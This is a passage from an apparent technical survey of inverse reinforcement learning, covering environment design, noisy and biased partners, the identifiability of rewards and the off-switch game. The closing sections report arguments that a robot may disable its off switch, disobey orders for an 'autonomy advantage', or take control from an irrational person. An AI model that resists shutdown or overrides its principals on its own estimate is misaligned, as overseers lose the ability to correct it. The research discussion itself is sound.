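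Amin and Singh turn the lottery into a complete procedure for a learner that can impose any transitions and sees the agent's whole reply. To find the best state, the learner pairs off the candidates and lets the agent choose within each pair, so each environment halves the number of candidates. It finds the worst state in the same way. It then gives each remaining state a gamble between the best and the worst, and runs all the searches in parallel. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 392 states and an error of 0.01, about 25 environments would be enough: 9 to find the best state, 9 for the worst and 7 for the gambles.

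### One environment can be enough

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove a more surprising result. It has two premises:

- the partner replies optimally;
- for any transition function, the helper has a commitment that creates it.

There is then a single commitment, with an optimal reply to it, that leaves only the positive affine transformations of the true reward.

The proof builds the environment out of lotteries, as in this example with three rooms. Rooms A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0. In every room, pushing left leads to each of the three rooms with probability 1/3. Pushing right has a different effect in each room.

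| Present room | Where a push to the right leads | Average reward in the next room |
|---|---|---|
| A | A with probability 1/6, B with 5/6 | 1.33 |
| B | A with probability 4/9, C with 5/9 | 1.33 |
| C | B with probability 2/5, C with 3/5 | 0.40 |

A left push also averages 1.33, so the partner is indifferent in rooms A and B and prefers left in C. Suppose it pushes left everywhere. A left push has the same effect in every room, so later steps are worth the same wherever the partner lands next, and the helper only has to compare the rewards in the next room.

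The unknown rewards are a, b and c. If left is at least as good as right in room A, then b is at most (a + 2c)/3. If left is at least as good in room B, then b is at least (a + 2c)/3. So b lies exactly one third of the way from c to a. The push in room C shows that a is at least as large as c, which fixes the direction of the scale. This leaves only 3, 1, 0 and its affine transformations. With N states, the general proof makes the partner indifferent in N − 1 of them and uses the last to fix the direction. The N − 1 states are arranged so that any reward with different spacing would make the observed action a mistake in at least one of them.

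This doesn't give the helper a way to learn the rewards, because it would already need to know that they are 3, 1 and 0 to fill in the probabilities in the table. The helper can test a guess by creating the environment that would be ideal if the guess were right, then checking whether the reply leaves only that guess and its affine transformations, but there are infinitely many guesses to test.

The test also depends on how the partner breaks ties. If it tosses a coin in rooms A and B, it pushes the same way in both only half the time. If it pushes right in A and left in B, the helper learns only that b is at least a third of the way up, because a partner who valued room B more highly would make the same two pushes. With ten states, nine coin tosses would all have to come out the same way, and the chance of that is 1 in 256.

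The result also requires the reward to depend only on the state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies an *entropy-regularised* expert, which gives up some reward to keep its choices random and so behaves much like a Boltzmann-rational partner. The paper finds that observing this expert in one environment isn't enough to identify the reward, but observing it in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to an added constant.

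Watching the expert in only one environment can miss part of the reward. Suppose rewards also depend on actions, and γ = 0.9. Every push that takes the cart into a certain cell earns an extra 0.9 points, and every push made from that cell loses 1 point. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 and the two cancel. The expert then behaves as if neither existed. If the doors change and one of the pushes that earned the bonus now leads to a different cell, it still earns the bonus but the matching penalty no longer follows, so the bonus can affect what the expert does.

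### Learning from one guess to the next

The premise that the helper can create any transitions fails in the maze, where no choice of doors can move the cart from one corner to the opposite one in a single step. Kleine Büning and colleagues call it very strong, and note that a helper often doesn't need the exact reward. Any reward that leads to the same best joint policy will do. Their algorithm for optimal partners works towards such a reward by trying out guesses:

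1. Commit to a policy and observe the partner's full reply.
2. Add the reply's inequalities to those from earlier episodes.
3. Choose a random direction in the space of rewards, and use a linear program to find the feasible reward that lies furthest in that direction. If the answer is a constant reward, choose another direction.
4. Work out the best joint policy for this reward, and commit to the helper's half of it in the next episode.

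The linear program considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1. This loses no generality because any reward can be shifted and scaled into that form. For example, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret of this algorithm goes to zero if the partner meets three conditions. The partner must reply optimally and break ties at random, and whenever a guess about the reward leads to a joint policy worse than the best one, some optimal reply by the partner must be suboptimal under that guess. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the possible rewards fall into finitely many groups, where rewards in the same group predict the same replies to a commitment. Each time the algorithm uses a guess that leads to a worse joint policy, there is some chance that the partner's reply rules out that guess's whole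 group, so eventually only guesses that lead to a best joint policy remain.

The condition can fail even when the helper could easily find out what it needs to know. Suppose the helper can open an east wing, a west wing or both, but opening both takes an extra step. One wing is worth 3 points, the other is worth 1 and the hall is worth nothing. The helper opens only the wing it thinks is better, because a perfect partner would go there anyway. The partner walks in whether or not the guess is right, so the helper learns nothing. If half of its guesses are wrong, the pair averages 2 points per episode. Opening both wings once would earn 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points because of the extra step, but it would show the helper which wing is better, and every later episode would earn 3.

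The proof also doesn't establish how long learning takes. Kleine Büning and colleagues expect this to depend on the helper's *influence*, a measure of how much its actions can change the probabilities of the next state. A helper with no influence is in the same position as an ordinary IRL observer. If the partner has no influence, its actions contain no information about the reward, so the helper can't learn it.

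### When the partner makes mistakes

A single slip can make the inequalities eliminate the true reward. For a Boltzmann-rational partner, Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore replace them with probabilities. The helper starts with a prior over rewards and another over the inverse temperature β, and uses Bayes' rule to update both after each trajectory:

P(r, β | data) ∝ P(r) P(β) × Π π₂(b | s, π₁, r, β)

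The product runs over every action the helper has seen the partner take. A reward is plausible if it makes those actions likely, given what the helper had committed to when the partner took each one.

Suppose the partner faces the same choice four times and pushes east three times and west once. At first, the helper thinks east and west are equally likely to be the better choice by one point, and that β is equally likely to be 1 or 3. After the four pushes, the probability that east is better is 91 per cent, and the probability that β is 1 is 74 per cent. The one push west is evidence both that west is better and that the partner is unreliable.

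With hundreds of states, the helper can't list every possible reward, so the algorithm samples them. It proposes steps between neighbouring rewards on a grid and accepts or rejects each one according to how well the new reward explains the data. It then averages the sampled rewards and values of β, and commits to a policy using the approximate planning method for Boltzmann partners.

A helper that uses the average reward can undervalue opening both wings, because the average doesn't account for the partner knowing which wing to choose. If the helper has no idea which wing is better, each has an average reward of 2. It then values opening one wing at 2 points and opening both at 1.8, although opening both would earn about 2.7 with a reliable partner.

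A partner's mistakes can also help the helper learn the reward. An optimal partner always takes 3 points over a lesser option, whether that option is worth 1 point or 2.9. A Boltzmann partner with β = 1 takes the 3 points 88 per cent of the time when the alternative is worth 1, but only 52 per cent when it is worth 2.9, so the helper can infer the gap between the rewards from the choice frequencies, without using a lottery. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove a general result of this kind for one-shot games in which a leader commits first and knows how noisy the follower is. If the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, m well-chosen commitments are enough to recover everything about the follower's payoffs that affects its behaviour, however many actions the follower has. With a perfectly rational follower,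 earlier methods could need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

In practice the leader sees the partner's choices, not their probabilities, and the partner rarely makes mistakes when payoffs differ widely. Wu and colleagues cite experiments with people that put the rationality coefficient at 7.6 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. With that coefficient, someone choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0 would choose wrongly about once in 2,000 tries, compared with 32 per cent of the time if the payoffs differed by 0.1. A leader that wants to learn from mistakes should therefore offer nearly equal options, much as it would with a lottery. This assumes that the partner errs in the way the model predicts. Without some such assumption, the leader can't tell from behaviour alone whether a choice reflects what the partner wants or a mistake.

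### The experiments of 2022

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested both algorithms with simulated partners, in the maze and in the same kind of random MDPs as before. They compared the algorithms with learning in one fixed environment, where the helper committed to a random policy, inferred the reward from the partner's response to that policy alone, and then played the best policy for the reward it had estimated.

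Averaged over 5 runs with optimal partners and full observation, the interactive helper had much lower regret per episode than the fixed-environment helper after only a few episodes. But the fixed-environment helper had seen just one reply, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of new environments from the benefit of more data.

The other comparison gave the interactive helper and the fixed-environment learner the same number of trajectories, with a new one in every episode. The partner was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, and the helper didn't know β and saw only trajectories. Averaged over 10 runs, both learners' estimates improved, but the interactive helper's improved considerably more. These results support the main claim for partners who follow the assumed model exactly, which includes knowing the helper's whole policy.

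In 2016, Amin and Singh had found a similar limit on learning from one environment. They simulated agents in 10×10 mazes where one cell was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried 100 random mazes with ten settings of a standard IRL method. Even with the best combination of maze and setting, the estimate for the cell it got most wrong was off by more than 5 points on average.

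*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pointed out that cooperative IRL still couldn't fully identify the reward because it used only one environment. It suggested combining cooperation with learning across several tasks, which is close to what the interactive helper does.

### Choosing environments for what they reveal

In both of the 2022 algorithms, the helper plays whatever looks best under its current estimate. It gets new evidence because that estimate changes, and it never chooses a commitment for what it would reveal. In later work, the learner deliberately picks an environment for what it would reveal, but the setting is simpler. An expert acts in the environment alone, and the aim is to minimize the number of demonstrations rather than the reward lost while learning.

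Kleine Buening (also spelled Kleine Büning), Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) proposed one such rule in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner holds a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment, it finds the lowest expected regret that any policy can achieve under that distribution. It then asks the expert for a demonstration in the environment where this minimum is highest. Regret is zero in an environment where no policy can earn anything, so the learner avoids asking the expert to do something impossible. It also doesn't use demonstrations to learn parts of the reward that never affect which policy is best.

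In a maze with three equally good goals and patches of lava, the learner found all three goals after three rounds with two demonstrations each. When the expert stayed in one maze, it kept going to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. The learner also failed to find all three with randomly generated mazes, partly because some had no route to a goal.

Harder tests used a continuous maze and three simulated robots. The learner saw 50 demonstrations in total, and the researchers used its estimated reward to train a policy for new environments. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random behaviour.

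| Task | Environments chosen by the rule | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Varying the environment clearly helped, but choosing the variations carefully beat choosing them at random only in the maze and on Swimmer. Copying the expert's actions scored 130 on Swimmer, so learning a reward was unnecessary there.

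The rule came without a guarantee of how many demonstrations it would need. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a different rule. The expert is entropy-regularised with a known temperature, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner has to find the weights using a fixed list of environments.

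For each environment, the learner calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour would change if the weights changed in a given direction. It divides this by the information it has already collected about that direction, and picks the environment with the largest ratio. Suppose the learner already has 8 units of information about east against west and 1 unit about north against south. One maze would add 4 units to the east–west comparison, and another would add 1 unit to the north–south comparison. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the learner picks the second maze. That maze adds less information in total, but more relative to what the learner has already collected.

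These calculations use the current estimate of the reward, which may be badly wrong at the start. The algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up phase in which it goes through the environments in turn. Villin and colleagues prove that, if the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and there aren't too many demonstrations per round, the loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward the environments can reveal. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate. Environments outside the list incur a further loss from any direction that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this loss.

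In simulation, choosing the environments helped a lot when they differed unevenly. With 100 random mazes, the learner without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. With ten random MDPs that differed unevenly, the worst loss in 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 without a warm-up and 0.136 with one, compared with 0.165 for the earlier regret rule, 0.196 for taking turns and 0.244 for a single environment. When the ten environments differed by similar amounts, the new rule did only slightly better than taking turns, and when they all gave the same information, choosing between them didn't help. The guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, although the version without one did better in these tests.

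The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal, which the regret rule would have avoided. In an open maze with every goal blocked, an entropy-regularised expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. The learner can infer this only because it knows the form of the expert's randomness. An exactly optimal expert would also have no reason to prefer any cell, but it could walk in circles or stand still, and the learner couldn't conclude much from either.

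Villin and colleagues show that if the assumed temperature is slightly wrong, the learner has an extra loss that further demonstrations don't remove. The bound on this loss grows with the square of the error, so the bound for a 10 per cent error is about a quarter of the bound for a 20 per cent error.

A helper in a joint task can lose reward by experimenting, and none of these selection rules takes that loss into account. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* does, for a leader and follower who each have their own cost function. The leader weighs how much an action would reveal about the follower against the action's cost to the leader. The paper proves that the leader's strategy converges to the best one when both cost functions are quadratic, and in simulations it converged faster than that of a leader that didn't explore. In each round of that game, however,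 the leader chooses a single action, whereas the helper in the maze has to choose a whole policy. Nobody has yet combined the 2026 selection rule with a partner whose reward is at stake in every episode.

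## Telling the partner's goals from its mistakes

So far, the helper learning the reward has had a partner who either chose perfectly or made random mistakes. Suppose instead that the partner does the same odd thing every day. A prize worth 3 points is three moves away by a short route and six by a long one, which passes a fountain after two moves. The partner always takes the long route.

The partner may enjoy the fountain. If passing it is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9, the long route is worth 0.81 × 1 + 0.53 × 3 = 2.40 and the short one 2.19, so the partner has made no mistake. It may instead be indifferent to the fountain and think the short route is a dead end. Or it may look only two moves ahead. Neither route reaches the prize within two moves of the fork, so a fountain worth just 0.1 points is enough to make the partner take the long route.

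The right kind of help depends on which explanation is true. The table gives what the pair earns in each case.

| Why the partner goes the long way | Helper does nothing | Helper points out the short route | Helper shuts the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It enjoys the fountain | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.19 |
| It doesn't know the short route | 1.59 | 2.19 | 0 |
| It looks only two moves ahead | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.19 |

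The zero applies when the long route is closed and the partner stays put because it believes there is no other way. The short-sighted partner already knows the map, so pointing at it changes nothing. Closing the long route does help this partner, because it then wanders through the only open door and finds the prize.

Pointing out the short route does no harm here, and it shows whether the partner just didn't know about it. To tell the other two explanations apart, the helper could try a maze with the fountain four moves along instead of two. A partner who enjoys the fountain would still go the long way (2.25 against 2.19), while a short-sighted one would see nothing in either direction and choose at random. This test works only because the helper had three explanations to choose from.

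### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can conclude without such a list. They write a person's policy as π = p(R). The reward R is what the person wants, and the *planner* p is whatever turns wants into actions, including every bias, false belief and limit on foresight. The observer has to recover both R and p from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π completely, so it would learn nothing new by watching for longer.

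Their first result is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof takes one line, since a rule that ignores the reward and always outputs π counts as a planner. The daily walk past the fountain is therefore compatible with loving the prize, hating it, or caring only about the colour of the doors.

Caution doesn't protect an observer who can't rule out any reward. Whatever policy π it follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward:

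max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. It holds because reversing the sign of a reward R turns the best policy into the worst. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Suppose one of two doors is worth 1 and the other −1, and you don't know which is which. Choosing the wrong door loses 2 points compared with choosing the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

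### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

The obvious reply is that endless theories fit any set of facts, and scientists get by because they prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They then describe three planner–reward pairs that fit any policy whatever:

- a person who wants nothing and carries out π mechanically;
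- a person who wants to take exactly the actions that π prescribes, and greedily takes them;
- a person who hates exactly those actions, and always does what they hate most.

Each of these pairs can be written as the shortest program for π plus a few extra lines. No pair that fits can have a much shorter program, because applying its planner to its reward produces π, so adding a few lines to the pair's program gives a program for π. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

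A helper that believed one of these pairs would mostly be useless. It could do more harm by believing a pair in which the reward is −R and the planner flips the sign of whatever reward it receives, then plans as the real one would. The two sign changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. Under this pair, a partner who walks around the lava to reach the prize actually wants the lava and dislikes the prize, but acts against its own goals. A helper that accepted this would try to push the partner into the lava.

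Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which two explanations of the same action are both plausible for a human. Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds four of a kind. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and calling makes sense under both.

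To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, they also need the true pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, which they conjecture but don't prove. They argue that a true account must state the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A true account has to separate that effect from how much each person likes chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in another order.

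This step is open to doubt. A complete policy covers every situation a person could face, and the shortest way to write it down may be to describe what they want and how they think. The true pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. But the reversed pair would be about as simple too, so simplicity still couldn't identify the true one.

### What new environments can't settle

If the partner is optimal, a helper can remove much of the uncertainty about the reward by changing the maze. But changing the maze can't rule out the reversed pair, which predicts the same action as the true pair in every maze the helper could build. It can't rule out the mechanical walker either, because that planner just copies what the partner does in every maze. Moving the fountain was informative only because the helper assumed that a partner who looks two moves ahead in one maze does the same in the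 next. A planner with no restrictions could look ahead a different number of moves in each maze.

The positive results avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance. Kleine Büning and colleagues, for example, assume that the partner replies optimally when they prove that one commitment can identify the reward. This rules out every other planner, including the reversed one, under which the partner does as badly as it can. A Boltzmann model with an unknown β allows more planners, but β still can't be negative. In a single choice, a partner with β = 1 who values east at 1 point and west at 0 behaves exactly like one with β = −1 who values east at −1 and west at 0. No record of choices could distinguish the two, so the helper has to assume that people tend to choose what they want.

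Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. The impossibility result applies to people too, yet people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

### How accurate does the assumption have to be?

Any assumption about how a person plans will be somewhat wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much this error affects the inferred reward. The learner assumes a model of the person and picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most likely. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probabilities of the person's actions to the model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree,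 and about 0.022 if a partner goes the long way 70 per cent of the time and the model gives that a probability of 60 per cent.

Their first theorem shows that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a person who differs from the model by as little as you like, in every state and under every reward. The observed actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the learner's squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

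In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end of the range earns more. The person's true reward favours low numbers, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval of actions next to 1. The learner sees a single action, at 1, and concludes that the reward favours high numbers. If the interval is narrow enough, this mistake barely affects the person's behaviour overall. But then the person would hardly ever choose an action inside the interval, and the proof relies on placing it exactly where the observed actions happen to be. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

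Their second theorem rules them out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Take the logarithm of an action's probability and plot it against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, so it has only one peak. An action that has become less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error

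where the model error is the KL divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. If c is 0.5, a divergence of 0.022 limits the expected squared error to about 0.09, which corresponds to an error of about 0.3 in θ.

With plenty of data, no model fits a person's choices better, on average, than the person's own probabilities do. At the true θ, the assumed model falls short of this limit by exactly the model error, so the best-fitting θ can fit better than the true one by at most that amount. Because the curve bends by at least c, the fit drops by at least cd²/2 at a distance d from the peak. The true θ therefore can't be so far from the peak that cd²/2 exceeds the model error.

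Ordinary behaviour can break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also give loose upper bounds on the model error for a partner with false beliefs about transitions or with the wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9, transition beliefs that are off by a total of 0.1 give a bound of 80.

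The experiments were more reassuring. In three grids with lava, a nearby reward of 1 and a distant reward of 3, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the learner's model of the person, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a falling craft onto a pad whose position the learner has to infer. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then changed the learner's assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to something closer to the imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as they did so. They saw no sign that a small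 model error caused a large mistake in the estimate.

None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right. They also measure model error by comparing the person with the model *at the true reward*. A learner that assumed the reversed planner would have a large error by this measure, but it could fit every observation perfectly by inferring the opposite reward, so it would have no evidence of the error. The theorem is a good reason to improve models of people, but a helper can't use it to check whether its own model is accurate.

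### Biases that reveal more than perfect play

A helper can learn more about its partner's goals from random slips, or from a bias it knows about, than from perfect play. An optimal partner takes the short route whether the fountain is worth nothing or 0.7 points, but a partner who looks only two moves ahead turns towards the fountain if it is worth anything.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated partners, giving the helper the exact form and strength of each bias. In small random MDPs with 64 possible rewards, every kind of bias they tried, except one that distorted the size of gains and losses, was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. In a driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way whatever its reward, so the helper's probability for the true reward stayed at about 25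 per cent. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed. The helper's probability for the true reward then rose to about 50 per cent. Chan and colleagues also prove that, in an extreme case, optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while a biased partner's behaviour reveals it completely.

A bias that the helper doesn't know about is much more dangerous. Suppose the helper thinks the fountain is equally likely to be worth 1 point or 0.1. It is actually worth 0.1, and the partner looks only two moves ahead, but the helper assumes a Boltzmann partner with β = 5 who sees the whole maze. Such a partner would go the long way 75 per cent of the time if the fountain were worth 1 point, but only 7 per cent of the time if it were worth 0.1. After watching the partner go the long way four times, the helper would put the odds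 at nearly 12,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong value, which is worse than the even odds it started with.

Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that treating a biased partner as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference at all. Assuming the wrong kind of partner mattered far more than which bias the partner had. This is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, because using a Boltzmann model for a short-sighted person isn't a small error.

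Even an approximate model of the partner's bias can help the helper infer the reward. When the helper assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it usually did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when the partner stopped planning after a few steps and the helper assumed heavy discounting, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues explain that they had to simulate all these partners because testing an inferred reward on real people would require knowing what those people wanted, which the researchers could find out only by making assumptions of their own.

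### Options the partner never considered

The partner who doesn't know the short route may plan perfectly among the routes it does know, and its mistake is that it considers too few options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one the shopper notices. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

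They simulated this in four grids with lava, giving the person one list of routes to choose from and the helper another. They measured regret against a helper that knew the person's real list. The wrong list did no harm at least half the time, because the helper still ended up with a good enough route. When the person's list lacked the best route but the helper's had all the same routes plus others, the average regret was 0.23. When each list also had routes that the other lacked, the average was 2.06, and the worst case was nearly 25.

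The large losses came from cases in which the person's choice was the worst route on the helper's list. Suppose the person has two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If the helper assumes the alternatives were all shorter and cooler, it concludes that the person wants a long walk through lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the helper a list generous enough to include everything the person considered, because it will then include whatever they rejected as worse. That doesn't help with the peanuts, where the shopper noticed only one packet and so didn't reject anything, or with a partner who knows only one route.

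### Learning from people who know different things

Several partners with different gaps in their knowledge can make up for one another. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the model of how people err and assume only a limit on how much each person loses by it. If someone's behaviour is at most ε worse than the best possible, then a reward is feasible only if

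best achievable reward − this person's reward ≤ ε

Each person adds a constraint of this form, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy them all. Suppose the rewards for going east and west sum to 1. If one person always goes east and loses at most 0.2 by doing so, east must be worth at least 0.4. If another always goes west and loses at most 0.1, east is worth at most 0.55. Adding people can only narrow this range, and the true reward stays in it as long as the stated limits on their losses are correct.

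Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close this method gets to the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal. The first applies when a mixture of the observed people comes close to that behaviour. The second doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal, but at least one person's constraint must exclude each seriously wrong reward. For that, the limits must be close to the people's actual losses.

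Their main experiment resembles the unknown short route. A 20×20 grid had 20 portals that served as shortcuts, and each simulated demonstrator knew only one. They measured the error in a learned reward as the gap between the highest score possible under it and the score it gave the truly best behaviour. Their method's average error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. The error of a standard method that treats demonstrators as noisy fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it assigned reward to the detours that nearly everyone took. In a second experiment, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly. A small language model trained with the new method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time once it had data from all five. The standard method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

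These are strong results for demonstrators whose only mistake is not knowing a shortcut. The weak point is the limit ε, which is another normative assumption. A small ε rules out the reversed reward, because under that reward the partner who walks to the prize would be losing a great deal. But a helper who doesn't know the reward can't easily tell how much the partner is losing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results, and they list the lack of a better method as a limitation. A helper with only one partner also can't use other demonstrators to fill the gaps in that partner's knowledge.

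### Obey, or act on the estimate?

A helper that remains unsure can let the partner decide. Whether it should depends on how unsure it is and how often the partner gets things wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The incentive to wait is

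Δ = E[ q(U) × U ] − max(E[U], 0)

where q(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

Suppose the action is a shortcut that is worth 1 point with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. A partner who never errs blocks only the bad shortcut, so waiting is worth 0.8. A Boltzmann partner with β = 1 allows a good shortcut 73 per cent of the time and a bad one 12 per cent, which makes waiting worth 0.54, so the helper should wait for either partner. With β = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.39, and the helper does slightly better by acting at once.

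Now suppose the helper has learned more and thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the shortcut is bad. Acting at once has an expected reward of 0.85, while waiting for the partner with β = 1 has an expected reward of 0.68. The partner is as reliable as before, but letting it veto the shortcut now lowers the expected reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that is certain of U should wait only for a rational person. Between these extremes, if the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

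Δ = σ² × E[q′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how steeply the person's approval rises as the action gets better. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it for no reason. The paper's example of when the robot should not wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows where to go, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

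A designer could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful, although one that is too certain has little reason to let an irrational person switch it off. In the paper's model, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

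*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a series of orders from which the robot can learn. Suppose east is always worth 1 point and west 0, and a partner with β = 1 tells the helper each day which way to go. An obedient helper earns 0.73 points a day on average. Another helper starts with no idea which side is better and receives the orders east, east, east, west. It now puts the probability that east is better at 88 per cent, so it expects 0.88 points from ignoring the last order and 0.12 from obeying it. In time it becomes almost certain and earns 1 point a day.

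Milli and colleagues call the difference, here 0.27, the *autonomy advantage*. They prove that a robot with a correct model can never expect to do worse by acting on its average estimate of the reward than by obeying, and that it should obey every order only if the person is rational. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is optimal. The worse the person's orders, the more the robot eventually gains from autonomy, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

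The same logic can justify not only ignoring an irrational person's order but also taking control away from them, because the robot that best serves their preferences would do so. If the robot could change how the person acts, it would gain by turning them into a perfect maximiser of their own reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument, and add that their framework cannot express a person's right to self-determination.

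The helper's model may also be wrong, which can make it do worse than simply obeying. Suppose the partner never errs, but the east side floods every fourth day. On those days, west is worth 1 point and east nothing. The orders are the same as before: east, east, east, west. An obedient helper earns 1 point every day. A helper whose model doesn't include floods treats each order to go west as a mistake, goes east anyway and averages 0.75. It can't detect its error by counting the orders, because a Boltzmann partner with β of about 1.1 would also order west a quarter of the time.

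Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with ten actions, where the reward depended on ten features of each action. When the robot's model left out some of the features, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. So a designer who is unsure what a person cares about should include too many features rather than too few.

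Milli and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the reward. A robot that uses the reward under which the orders are most likely, with no prior, follows a person's first order whenever any robot that estimates the reward from orders would. A wrong value of β doesn't change its actions, because β only rescales its estimate and leaves the ranking of actions the same. A robot that uses the average estimate is optimal if its model is right, but a wrong β can change what it does. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

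They propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it infers a reward from that order alone and checks whether that reward would lead it to choose the same action. If the actions often differ, people are giving orders that no reward in the model can justify, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the test wouldn't detect the floods. The helper has only two directions to choose from, so some reward justifies any single order. It would pass the test and keep going east on the days when the partner was right to send it west.

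## When the partner acts in order to inform the helper

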